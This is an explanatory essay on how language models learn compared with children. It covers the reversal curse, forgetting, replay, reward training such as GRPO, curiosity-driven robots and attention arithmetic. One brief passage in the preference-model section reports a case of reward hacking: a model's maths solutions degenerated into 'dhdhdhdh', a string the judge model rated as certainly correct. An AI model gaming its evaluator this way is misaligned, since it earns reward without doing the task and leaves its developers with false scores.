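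Adding vision didn't improve the models' language either. After training on BabyView's images and speech together, one design's score on text-only tests fell from 72.4 to 71.4 percent and the other's from 58.8 to 54.6. Children may do better because they already see well when they start learning words, whether they inherit that ability or develop it in their first months. They also follow a speaker's gaze, and toddlers who are more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster. A model that treats every sentence as equally likely to describe the scene can't use these cues.

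### Mistakes that come and go

Many English-speaking children say "went" early on, later say "goed" some of the time, and eventually go back to "went". Their accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then recovers, so psychologists call the pattern U-shaped learning. The traditional explanation is that a child first memorises "went", then discovers the rule of adding "-ed" and applies it too widely.

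In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a small network could produce the same pattern without an explicit rule. The network learned to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense by adjusting its weights after each error. The researchers first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The weights shifted towards "-ed", which made the network worse on the irregular verbs until further training corrected the errors.

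Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the dip came from the sudden change in the list of verbs, and that the language children hear doesn't change so abruptly. Gary Marcus and colleagues found in 1992 that children make this mistake in only a few percent of their irregular past tenses, so the dip is much shallower than its name suggests. In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell answered part of the objection by training a recurrent network on thousands of verbs from the start. The network learned nearly all of them, and it still got some verbs right, then wrong, then right again.

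A U-shaped curve is poor evidence that a child has discovered a rule, because gradually adjusting a network's weights can also produce that curve. It is equally poor evidence that children learn as networks do. How a learner handles unfamiliar verbs is more informative, and a small model can fail badly at this. After training on 10 million words of family conversation, Padovani and colleagues' dialogue model scored about zero on a test of past tenses for invented verbs.

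## Learning in context, learning in weights, and forgetting

Rumelhart and McClelland's network got worse at irregular verbs while it learned regular ones, because both depended on the same weights. A language model can also learn without changing its weights, as when it reads the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool and then uses the tool correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to in-weight learning, which is slower and changes the weights. In-weight learning lasts beyond the current input, until later training overwrites it.

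### One fact, learned twice

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Researchers invented both the person and the title, so the fact could not have been in the model's original training data.

The quick way is to put the sentence in the prompt, followed by the question "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" In the attention layers, the title in the question can pick up information from the earlier mention of the title, which already carries information from the name before it. This raises the probability that the answer begins with "Daphne". The fact exists only in the numbers the network computes for this input. In a new conversation without the sentence, the probability of "Daphne" is as low as before.

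The slow way is to train the model on the sentence. Suppose the model initially gives the correct next token after "Daphne Barrington is the director of" a probability of 0.001. Each update raises that probability slightly, and after many repetitions, usually in varied wording, it might reach 0.5. The model can then use the fact in every later conversation without anyone restating it.

However, this training raised the probability of the title given the name. The loss never included the probability of the name given the title, so training did not optimize for it.

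### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 different wordings. Some facts always had the name first, as in the Barrington example, and others always had the description first. When a question followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly 50 percent of the time for name-first facts and 96.7 percent for description-first facts. When the question reversed the order, the model's accuracy was 0 and 0.1 percent, respectively. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

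Other model sizes, other training settings and a larger dataset made no difference. Including some facts in both orders in the training text could have taught the model that such statements can be reversed, but this didn't help either. Yet a model like GPT-4 easily reverses a statement that appears in its prompt, so the failure doesn't come from misunderstanding the logic.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and the company may have trained the model not to reveal information about individuals. Llama models without such post-training showed the same imbalance.

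The curse persisted when Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested for it in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models on most facts in both orders and on a few in only one, then asked about those few in reverse. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction still scored close to zero. Models trained to fill in hidden words did better. So did ordinary next-token models that were given a copy of the passage with gaps, followed by the full passage, and trained to predict the full version.

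| Facts about | Filling in hidden words | Predicting a passage after a copy with gaps | Either method, if training never hides the first-named item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that a model learns to answer in the reverse direction only if training sometimes makes it predict in that direction, which is why these methods work. The other two columns are harder to compare because the models in the last two rows differed in much more than their objective. The hidden-word model was BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the other was Gemma 3, with 4 billion.

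Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked inside the models that had succeeded. If a model stored one fact that it could read from either end, its internal numbers for the two directions should be more alike than those for unrelated facts. Instead, they were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. The models seem to have stored two separate entries, although the test could have missed a more complicated link between them.

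Developers can largely avoid the problem by training on both orders, which *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found nearly removes the difference in accuracy. Many well-known facts already appear on the web in both orders. Some apparent failures aren't failures, because the reversed statement isn't always true. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid reversal. For example, "A robin is a bird" doesn't imply that a bird is a robin.

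Berglund and colleagues assume that a person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. They didn't test people, but they are surely right about a fact like this. People do have trouble with order in other cases, such as reciting the alphabet backwards. But a person who has understood a sentence usually remembers a relation between two things, whereas next-token training rewards a model only for continuing the text.

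### Which kind of learning generalises better

A fair comparison must give both kinds of learning the same information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, invented sets of facts that pretraining could not have covered. They either placed the facts in a model's input (in-context learning) or trained the model on them (fine-tuning). In-context learning handled several kinds of inference more flexibly, including reversals. Fine-tuned models also managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of related knowledge.

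Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to give in-weight learning some of this flexibility. They had a model draw inferences from the facts in its input, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning text, much as a student might work out the consequences of a chapter before an exam. The trained model generalised better, which suggests that part of the weakness of in-weight learning comes from training on bare statements.

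A standard model's ability to learn in context comes from earlier changes to its weights. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni demonstrated this in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They gave people a puzzle in which invented words stood for coloured circles or operations on them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. After seeing 14 examples, people interpreted new combinations correctly about 80 percent of the time.

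Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on thousands of such puzzles, with each puzzle's examples in its input. The words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, so storing a word's meaning in the weights didn't help. Training could lower the loss only by making the network better at working out meanings from examples. With its weights fixed, the network solved new puzzles about as well as people did.

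Critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks lack this ability to recombine familiar parts. The experiment is good evidence that a standard transformer can acquire it. But the network needed many thousands of practice puzzles of the same kind, and in a separate test it failed completely when the correct answers were longer than any it had seen in training. People can recombine familiar parts in a puzzle that is new to them, though they have had years of practice with language.

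Jacob Russin and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks learning both in context and in their weights reproduce two trade-offs found in people. One concerns the order of examples. People tend to learn a task with a clear rule better when similar examples are grouped, and a task without one better when the examples are mixed. The networks showed the same pattern. They learned the rules in context, where grouping helped, but had to learn the other tasks in their weights, where training on one group at a time damaged what they had learned from the previous group.

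The other trade-off is between flexibility and retention. A network that solves a task in context makes few errors, so its weights change little and it retains little once the examples are gone. People also often remember more from practice they find difficult. Russin and colleagues compare in-context learning to working memory, which holds information for a short time in the activity of neurons, and in-weight learning to changes in synapses. The comparison is about behaviour, so it doesn't show that the brain uses anything like attention or backpropagation.

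### Why new training erases old knowledge

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involved the number one, such as 4 + 1. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on 17 sums that involved two. The network learned the new sums but quickly lost the old ones. McCloskey and Cohen then copied an experiment from 1959 in which people learned one list of word pairs and then another with the same first words. The people still remembered about half of the first list after learning the second, but the network forgot it entirely. This abrupt loss became known as catastrophic forgetting.

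Forgetting can happen in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network's output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, and training has set both weights to 1 so that it outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. A new example requires an output of 0 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Because x2 is 0, w2 has no effect on this example, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged and lowers w1 to 0. The network now gets the new example right, but its output for the old one has dropped from 2 to 1.

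The network could answer both examples correctly with w1 = 0 and w2 = 2, but the gradient for the new example contains no information about the old one. If the trainer instead alternates between the two examples and trains on each until the error disappears, w1 goes from 0 to 0.5 and back to 0, while w2 rises to 1.5. In the next round w2 reaches 1.75, and it continues to approach 2 in later rounds. Each round halves the remaining error on the old example.

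Pretraining mostly avoids catastrophic forgetting by mixing its material, so that almost any stretch of training contains web pages, code and science. Forgetting becomes a problem when new material is added to a finished model. Training the model only on last week's news, for example, could damage its mathematical ability. Mixing in older material reduces the damage, but that material has to be kept, and training on it again uses more computation.

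### A fast memory and a slow one

People learn one thing after another without losing most of what they knew. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does this with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus records individual events quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap very little, so a new memory rarely disturbs an old one. The cortex learns slowly from many events, which lets it find what they have in common. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays stored events, and the cortex learns from them a little at a time, mixing them with what it already knows.

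The theory explains why amnesia can prevent new memories from forming but spare old ones. Henry Molaison, known in the literature as H.M., had surgery in 1953 that removed much of his hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards he could form hardly any lasting memories of new events, but he kept his language and many memories from his youth. If those memories had already reached his cortex, losing the hippocampus would not remove them. He also got better at skills such as drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised.

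McClelland and colleagues illustrated the need for slow learning with a network that had learned facts about several plants and animals, including that birds fly and fish swim. They then taught it about penguins, birds that swim but can't fly. When they trained it only on penguins, the network learned quickly but began to make mistakes about other animals. When they mixed penguins with the earlier examples, it learned more slowly but kept nearly everything it knew.

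The hippocampal plasticity that creates a place cell after a single event is a plausible mechanism for the fast half of the theory. A language model's input also works as a fast store, because it holds a new event exactly and without changing the weights. But a standard model lacks the replay that would transfer the event from the input to the weights.

A model can also benefit from going back to its original experience instead of relying on its weights. In *Latent learning*, another 2025 paper, Lampinen, McClelland and colleagues put relevant training examples back into models' input. The models could then use the information in ways that training alone had not made possible. The researchers argue that a record of specific events does more than protect against forgetting, because a learner often doesn't know at the time what a fact will be useful for.

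### Replaying a child's days

*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) tests replay on the speech that real children hear. It trains eight separate models on recordings of eight children from *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026). That project recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. It collected about 1.18 million hours, counting every camera and microphone separately. *Science* has since published *The Richness of Experience*, according to the Russian news site N + 1 (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*).

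Each model started with random weights and processed sound instead of text. One network learned to sort each 20 milliseconds of speech into one of 512 kinds of sound. A second network, a transformer, learned to predict which sound would come next. The speech came in the order the child had heard it, starting at two hours a day and rising to eight by the age of 14 months. At the end of each simulated day, the model trained again on speech sampled from earlier days, favoring recent days.

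Raviv and colleagues give the most detailed results for a girl they call Coral. Her model received about 10 million words of speech a year. It learned very little when each day's speech was presented once, and still did poorly with up to five presentations. It needed about 25 to 30, after which further replay added little. With replay, the model learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English, and it learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist by 24 months.

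Replay could not make up for missing speech. When the researchers gave the model 30 percent of each day's recordings, it learned only 80 words from the checklist, and with 10 percent it learned none.

The benefit of replay fits the theory of complementary learning systems, but with 25 exposures and eight hours of speech a day, the model goes through 192 hours of replay every simulated night. The 25 exposures are also well above the ten passes that BabyLM's organisers accept as plausible for a child. Recordings from rats show that the brain can replay an event many times faster than it happened, so a large amount of replay may be possible, but nobody has shown that infants replay speech on this scale. More replay can also mean more weight updates, so some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than protection against forgetting.

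The models learned half of the checklist at about the same age as the children. Across a range of vocabulary milestones, their timing differed by an average of 22 days. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers set three features of each model using the child's own progress. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set the number of updates per hour, and the age at which the child knew half the checklist to set when word learning sped up. They then chose the number of exposures that gave the best match. The models matched the steepness of the children's learning curves less closely, typically starting late and then learning faster than the children.

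The training schedule gave the models more speech as they "grew up" and strengthened the updates to the network that learned words, so their accelerating vocabulary growth is not a clear exception to the steady returns that Frank found in GPT-2.

The models and children also didn't learn the same thing. Parents reported which words their child understood, and after 16 months the researchers extrapolated those figures. A model counted as having learned a word if it had confidently predicted the word's sounds at least 15 times. It had no way to learn that "ball" refers to a ball. Its listening task was also easier, because the researchers replaced the original recordings with synthetic speech made from transcripts, which had no background noise or overlapping voices. The study gives good evidence that everyday speech contains enough information for a learner to find sounds and recurring words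 without built-in knowledge of language, but it doesn't show that children find them in the same way.

### How deployed systems carry knowledge forward

The language models that people use at work generally don't update their weights after each conversation. Their developers carry information forward in other ways, mostly by putting text back into the input.

The simplest is a long input. DeepSeek-V4 can take a million tokens, enough for several long books or a large collection of code, although long inputs take a lot of computing to process. During a single job, the input can hold everything the model has read and tried. When it gets too full, many programs ask the model to summarise the work and continue from the summary, so the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

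Written notes carry information between jobs. An assistant can record that a user prefers short answers or that a certain test always fails on Windows, and the program around it inserts those notes into later inputs. Coding assistants such as Claude Code also read a file of project instructions when they start. Retrieval is used for collections too large to fit in the input. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to the current question and copies them into the input. If the search misses the right passage, the model has no access to it.

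Periodic retraining does change the weights. A company can train a new version on more recent text and, where its terms allow, on records of how people used the old one. The changes can take months to reach users. All users also get the same update, so an assistant that misunderstood one firm's accounts in March won't necessarily understand them better in September. Some experimental architectures update certain weights while they run, but most deployed systems don't remember this way.

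People disagree about whether all this amounts to learning on the job. Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that it doesn't. He imagined teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away after the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. No student would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became. On this view, an employee becomes valuable by absorbing thousands of small corrections, many of which nobody could write down.

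People who think notes and long inputs may be enough can point out that employees also depend heavily on documents, and that a model reads them far faster. A note is easy to inspect and correct, and a company can immediately give it to a thousand copies of an assistant. Lampinen and colleagues found that models often reason more flexibly about information in their input than about information from fine-tuning, which also supports this approach.

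Both sides are probably right about different kinds of work. Learning where a firm keeps its contracts mostly requires having the right facts at hand, and notes can supply those well. Learning to negotiate those contracts involves judgment that is hard to put into words, and Lake and Baroni's experiment suggests that a model can improve from examples in its input only where its earlier training has prepared it to. A model that already negotiates well might need only a few notes about the firm, while one that negotiates badly might not improve however many notes it had.

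Companies also have reasons unrelated to the transformer for leaving the weights unchanged. Any transformer can continue training after its release, but a separate copy for each customer would be expensive to run, and a shared copy might expose one customer's secrets to another. Every update would also need testing, because it could break something that worked before.

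## Learning from reward and instruction

Before releasing a model, companies train it on its own attempts using reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that most resembles a person practising. They rarely change the model's weights after release.

### From a score to a change in the weights

Suppose a model is asked how many minutes there are in two and a half days. It writes four attempts, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A program compares each final answer with the correct answer, 3,600. If only the first attempt is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

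Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. The training program changes the weights to make every token in the successful attempt more probable and every token in the failed attempts less probable, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. The model then writes new attempts with the new weights.

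GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not the step was right. If a failed attempt begins correctly with "2.5 × 24 = 60 hours" and goes wrong later, the correct step becomes less likely along with the mistake. But if all four attempts begin with that step, the one large push up and the three small pushes down cancel out, and only the parts where the attempts differ have an effect. Over many attempts, steps that help tend to gain probability, although a single attempt is an unreliable guide to which steps those are. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

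Many tasks have no answer key, so developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a second network, called a preference model, to score the better one higher. They can also use a language model as the judge. The model in training may then learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, described an example in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. A model's mathematics scores suddenly became perfect because its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge rated as certainly correct.

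### How much one attempt can teach

A pass-or-fail score contains very little information. In a 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared it with next-token prediction in the simplest case, where the answer is one token long and the model gives it a probability of p. Next-token prediction reveals the right answer, which provides −log p bits. A score reveals only whether the model's guess was right, which provides on average

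H(p) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

The table also shows how often all the scores in a group of eight attempts, the number used for Instella-MoE, would be the same.

| Success rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from pass or fail | Groups of eight with identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 99.99% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 43% |
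| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 92% |

The score is more informative only when the model already succeeds more than half the time. Patel adds that each tenfold increase in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, so a model that started with one success in 100,000 attempts would spend most of its training in the range where scores provide almost no information.

The gap between reward and text widens as attempts get longer. A pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit on average, even for a 10,000-token attempt, whereas ordinary text provides a signal at every token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the upper limit for text at about 16 bits per token, or 11 once a model knows how common each token is. Even at Instella-MoE's final loss, 10,000 tokens of text provide about 25,000 bits.

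Much of that information is useless. In Patel's example, training on "Bob's favorite color is" pushes the model towards whichever colour someone happened to write next. Ordinary text also provides little information about a model's own mistakes. If a model tends to drop minus signs, the habit raises its loss on only a few tokens out of hundreds when it trains on someone else's solution. But when it solves the problem itself, one dropped sign can make the answer wrong, so scoring the answer penalises the habit much more directly.

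*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren, 2026) uses a similar argument to explain why reward training can noticeably improve a strong pretrained model in as few as ten updates. Beren speculates that reward training works this quickly because the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern something else. As evidence, Beren says that reward training beats fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning has a signal at every token.

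That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods raise the probability of the same tokens in a successful attempt. Reward training may do better mainly because it also uses failed attempts, which cancel out the effect of steps that appear in both successes and failures.

Beren agrees that rewards contain too little information to teach a model language from scratch. A pretrained model may need only a small adjustment, but rewards can't help unless it sometimes succeeds, which is one reason developers first train it on expert examples.

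### Reward prediction error

The best-understood reward signal in the brain comes from neurons that release dopamine. Wolfram Schultz recorded these neurons in monkeys that received a drop of juice after a light or sound. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After the monkeys learned the sequence, the neurons fired at the light or sound instead. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped when the juice was due.

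In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matches the error used in temporal-difference learning, a method developed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In a simplified form, the error is

δ = r + V(now) − V(a moment ago)

where r is any reward just received and V is the reward the learner still expects. Suppose a chess player thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning, then makes a careless move and sees that her chance has fallen to 20 percent. If a win is worth 1, the error is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and she gets it straight away. GRPO would wait until she lost the game and then mark down all her moves.

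Developers can train a second network to estimate V for a language model, but Beren reports that this works less well than GRPO-style methods. In the brain, dopamine signals cause learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats just as an expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

Most of this evidence comes from simple tasks. Karpathy thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball, and hardly at all for solving problems. The blogger Zvi disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because he finds that thinking of people as reward learners helps him predict their behaviour and his own, though this is an impression rather than a test. He adds that people don't learn from reward alone, since they also choose what to practise.

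### Curiosity

Children explore without anyone rewarding them. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025; published in *Science Advances*, July 2026) tested whether curiosity helps simulated robots learn to follow commands. Each robot had two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. Six verbs, six colours and five objects gave 180 possible commands, such as "push left magenta dumbbell". The robots practised 60 of these and were tested on the other 120.

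Every robot received a reward for carrying out a command. The curious ones received an additional reward when the result of an action changed their internal estimate of their situation. If a robot predicted that a pillar would slide and it toppled instead, the robot received a larger reward than one whose prediction was right. The part of the network that made predictions learned to reduce these surprises, so familiar actions gradually stopped earning the additional reward, which gave the robot an incentive to try new ones.

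After 60,000 rounds of training, robots given a curiosity reward succeeded on 85.1 percent of the commands they had not practised, compared with 41 percent for robots without it. The robots without the reward reached 80.8 percent after twice as much training, so curiosity made learning about twice as fast but wasn't essential. *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, reports that the robots knocked objects over midway through training, although no task required it.

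The robots also learned from a voice that named any goal they achieved, even if it was the wrong one. Naming one of 180 goals can provide up to 7.5 bits of information, so after a failed attempt, hearing the name of the goal achieved could be much more informative than receiving a score of zero.

When Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands, nine of ten robots at first did well on them, then got worse, then recovered, as children do with irregular verbs. Without the swap, all ten improved steadily. As with verbs, the shared pattern doesn't show that the robots and children learn in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that learning over 60,000 trials is slow and that the robots had no earlier experience or social help. Doubling the speed of learning would explain only a tiny part of the gap in data between models and people.

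### Imitation and explanation

*Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) concludes that imitation plays a major role in learning language but can't easily account for all the sounds infants explore, since adults don't go through sounds systematically in front of them. Imitation can also work together with trial and error. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song matches. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played distorting noise over parts of finches' songs and found that dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable. The bird seems to use prediction errors to bring its song closer to the adult's.

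People can also learn by explaining things to themselves. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked one group of schoolchildren to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation as they read it. These children learned more than others who read the text twice. Karpathy similarly thinks that people use books as prompts for their own thinking.

Instruction can discourage children from exploring on their own. Elizabeth Bonawitz, Laura Schulz and colleagues found in 2011 that preschoolers explored a new toy less after an adult had deliberately taught them one thing it did. The children apparently inferred that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. This is a reasonable inference from very little evidence, but it depends on understanding what the teacher is trying to do.

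People can also learn from a single failure. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who learns a great deal from a failed company, but hardly any of it from the one bit of information that it failed. She can remember which customers left and why, and work out what she should have done. Karpathy calls current reward training "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields one number, which training then applies to every token. He says a person would instead review which parts of a solution went well.

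### Whether imitating text is the wrong starting point

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of AI agents will surpass people by learning mainly from experience. In a later interview with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton argued that language models are a bad basis for such agents. An agent that learns from experience acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model learns what a person wrote in a given situation, so in his view it predicts what people would say rather than what will happen in the world. Sutton also says that without a goal, no response is better than another and there is no way to check knowledge against the truth.

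Patel replied that pretraining gives a model reasonable first guesses, so some of its attempts succeed and it can learn from the rewards. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because a system can compute the consequences of each step, whereas it has to learn the consequences of acting in the world. He also expects researchers who start from human knowledge to get locked into it.

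In a follow-up for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation is reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long. This is partly true. Suppose a model earned a reward of 1 for guessing the next token in a text and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward would be p, the probability it gave the correct token. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so for that token, reward training would on average push the weights in the same direction as next-token prediction, though more weakly. But this doesn't answer Sutton's main objection, because the text stays the same whatever the model guesses.

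The objection is much weaker against reward training, because a model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the failed tests is learning from the consequences of what it did. Sutton has a stronger argument when he says that this learning shouldn't stop at release. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, his co-founder Khurram Javed accepts any amount of pretraining and post-training as long as the model continues to learn afterwards.

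Sutton also argues there that animals never learn from examples of correct behaviour, because nobody can show them how to move their muscles. A child who hears "Paris" still has to discover how to say it. Sutton is right about muscles, but the child learns the word from someone else, as the finch learns its song.

Karpathy takes a position between these two. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a system the built-in abilities that animals inherit. He thinks neither pretraining nor current reward training works the way human learning does. He still thinks reward training improves on imitation, because a model can find solutions nobody has shown it.

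### Learning from written feedback

Some newer methods replace the single score with written feedback. When a program crashes, the error message often indicates what went wrong, but ordinary reward training reduces it to a score of zero. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use the message to work out which parts of an attempt to change.

Suppose a model writes a loop that runs one step too far, and the program fails with an error message about reading past the end of a list. The researchers add the message to the model's input and calculate the probability it now gives each token of its original attempt. The probability of the token that set the loop's limit might fall from 0.7 to 0.1, while most others hardly change. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the message towards those it gives with it, which mainly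 makes the mistaken token less likely.

Hübotter and colleagues report that their method also outperforms standard reward training when the only feedback is a score. In that case, they use a successful attempt as feedback for failed ones.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related approach in which a model answers a question, receives a critique, and writes a second answer. Training then makes the model more likely to give the improved answer on its first attempt, without a critique.

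These methods are closer to how a person reviews a failure, and they turn something the model can do in context into a lasting change in its weights. They work only if the model can already understand the feedback, so they depend heavily on pretraining. Misleading feedback would also produce a misleading teacher. Karpathy said in 2025 that he had seen promising ideas of this kind but no convincing demonstration at the scale of the largest models. He noted that companies may not publish what they have tried.

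## What attention computes, what it costs and what it cannot do

Next-token prediction and reward training work on many kinds of network. The transformer differs from the others in its attention layers, which give it direct access to every earlier token but need more computation and memory as the input gets longer.

### Attention by hand

An attention layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three sets of weights, which produces a query, a key and a value for that token. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value the first one receives. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation as

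Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of a query and a key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights in each row add up to 1.

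The table gives invented numbers for the three tokens "Anna", "slept" and "she", with d = 4.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 10) |
| she | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (4, 0) |

For each token, a language model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. "Anna" comes first, so all its weight is on itself and its output is its own value, (10, 0). The query for "slept" has a dot product of 2 with both available keys, so the two weights are equal and the output is (5, 5), halfway between the two values.

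For "she", the dot products are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The output is

0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (4, 0) ≈ (7.6, 0.9)

Most of this comes from "Anna", which could help later layers represent who "she" is.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, the length of the keys. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. Very large scores would give one token almost all the weight, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients would then be too small for the network to learn well.

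A layer does several of these calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own weights. The original transformer had eight per layer. A single head produces only one weighted average for each token, while several heads can pick up different kinds of information. The formula does not account for word order, so swapping "Anna" and "slept" would leave the output for "she" unchanged. Transformers therefore usually add position information, either to the tokens or inside the attention calculation.

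### Training on every position at once

During training, the whole text is available, so a transformer can calculate all the scores in QKᵀ with one matrix multiplication and make a prediction at every position. For a text of 4,096 tokens, a traditional recurrent network needs 4,096 successive steps in each layer, while the number of successive steps in an attention layer doesn't depend on the length.

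Attention takes less work than recurrence on short texts but more on long ones. For n tokens, each represented by w numbers, Vaswani and colleagues give the number of operations per layer as roughly n² × w for attention and n × w² for recurrence. With w = 512, as in their standard model, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence on a 50-token sentence. With w = 2,048, as in Instella-MoE, it takes 64 times as many on a text of 131,072 tokens.

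Attention also shortens the path between distant words. Information from the first token can reach the last in one layer, whereas in a recurrent network it has to be preserved through every update in between. The error signals used in training follow the same path backwards, so a long path makes relations between distant words harder to learn.

Transformers process tokens in parallel during training but generate text one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Some newer recurrent models can also train in parallel, so parallel training is no longer a reason to prefer attention to every alternative.

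### Exact recall and copying

A recurrent model has to fit everything it may need later into a summary of fixed size. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limits how much text the model can copy. A summary of b bits can be in at most 2^b states. If there are more possible texts than states, some texts must lead to the same state, and the model can't reproduce them all. A summary of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has room for about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

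A transformer with two layers can copy much longer texts by finding an earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and outputting the token that followed them. If it is copying "k t b q m" and has just written "t b", it finds "t b" in the original and writes "q". The method fails if the same run of tokens occurs twice, followed by different tokens each time.

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent model, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. All had about 160 million weights. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. In another test, models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately as the strings got longer, while the best transformer remained nearly perfect at 1,000 tokens. That transformer's accuracy began to fall when the strings contained repeated runs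 of five or more tokens, which suggests it was using the lookup method.

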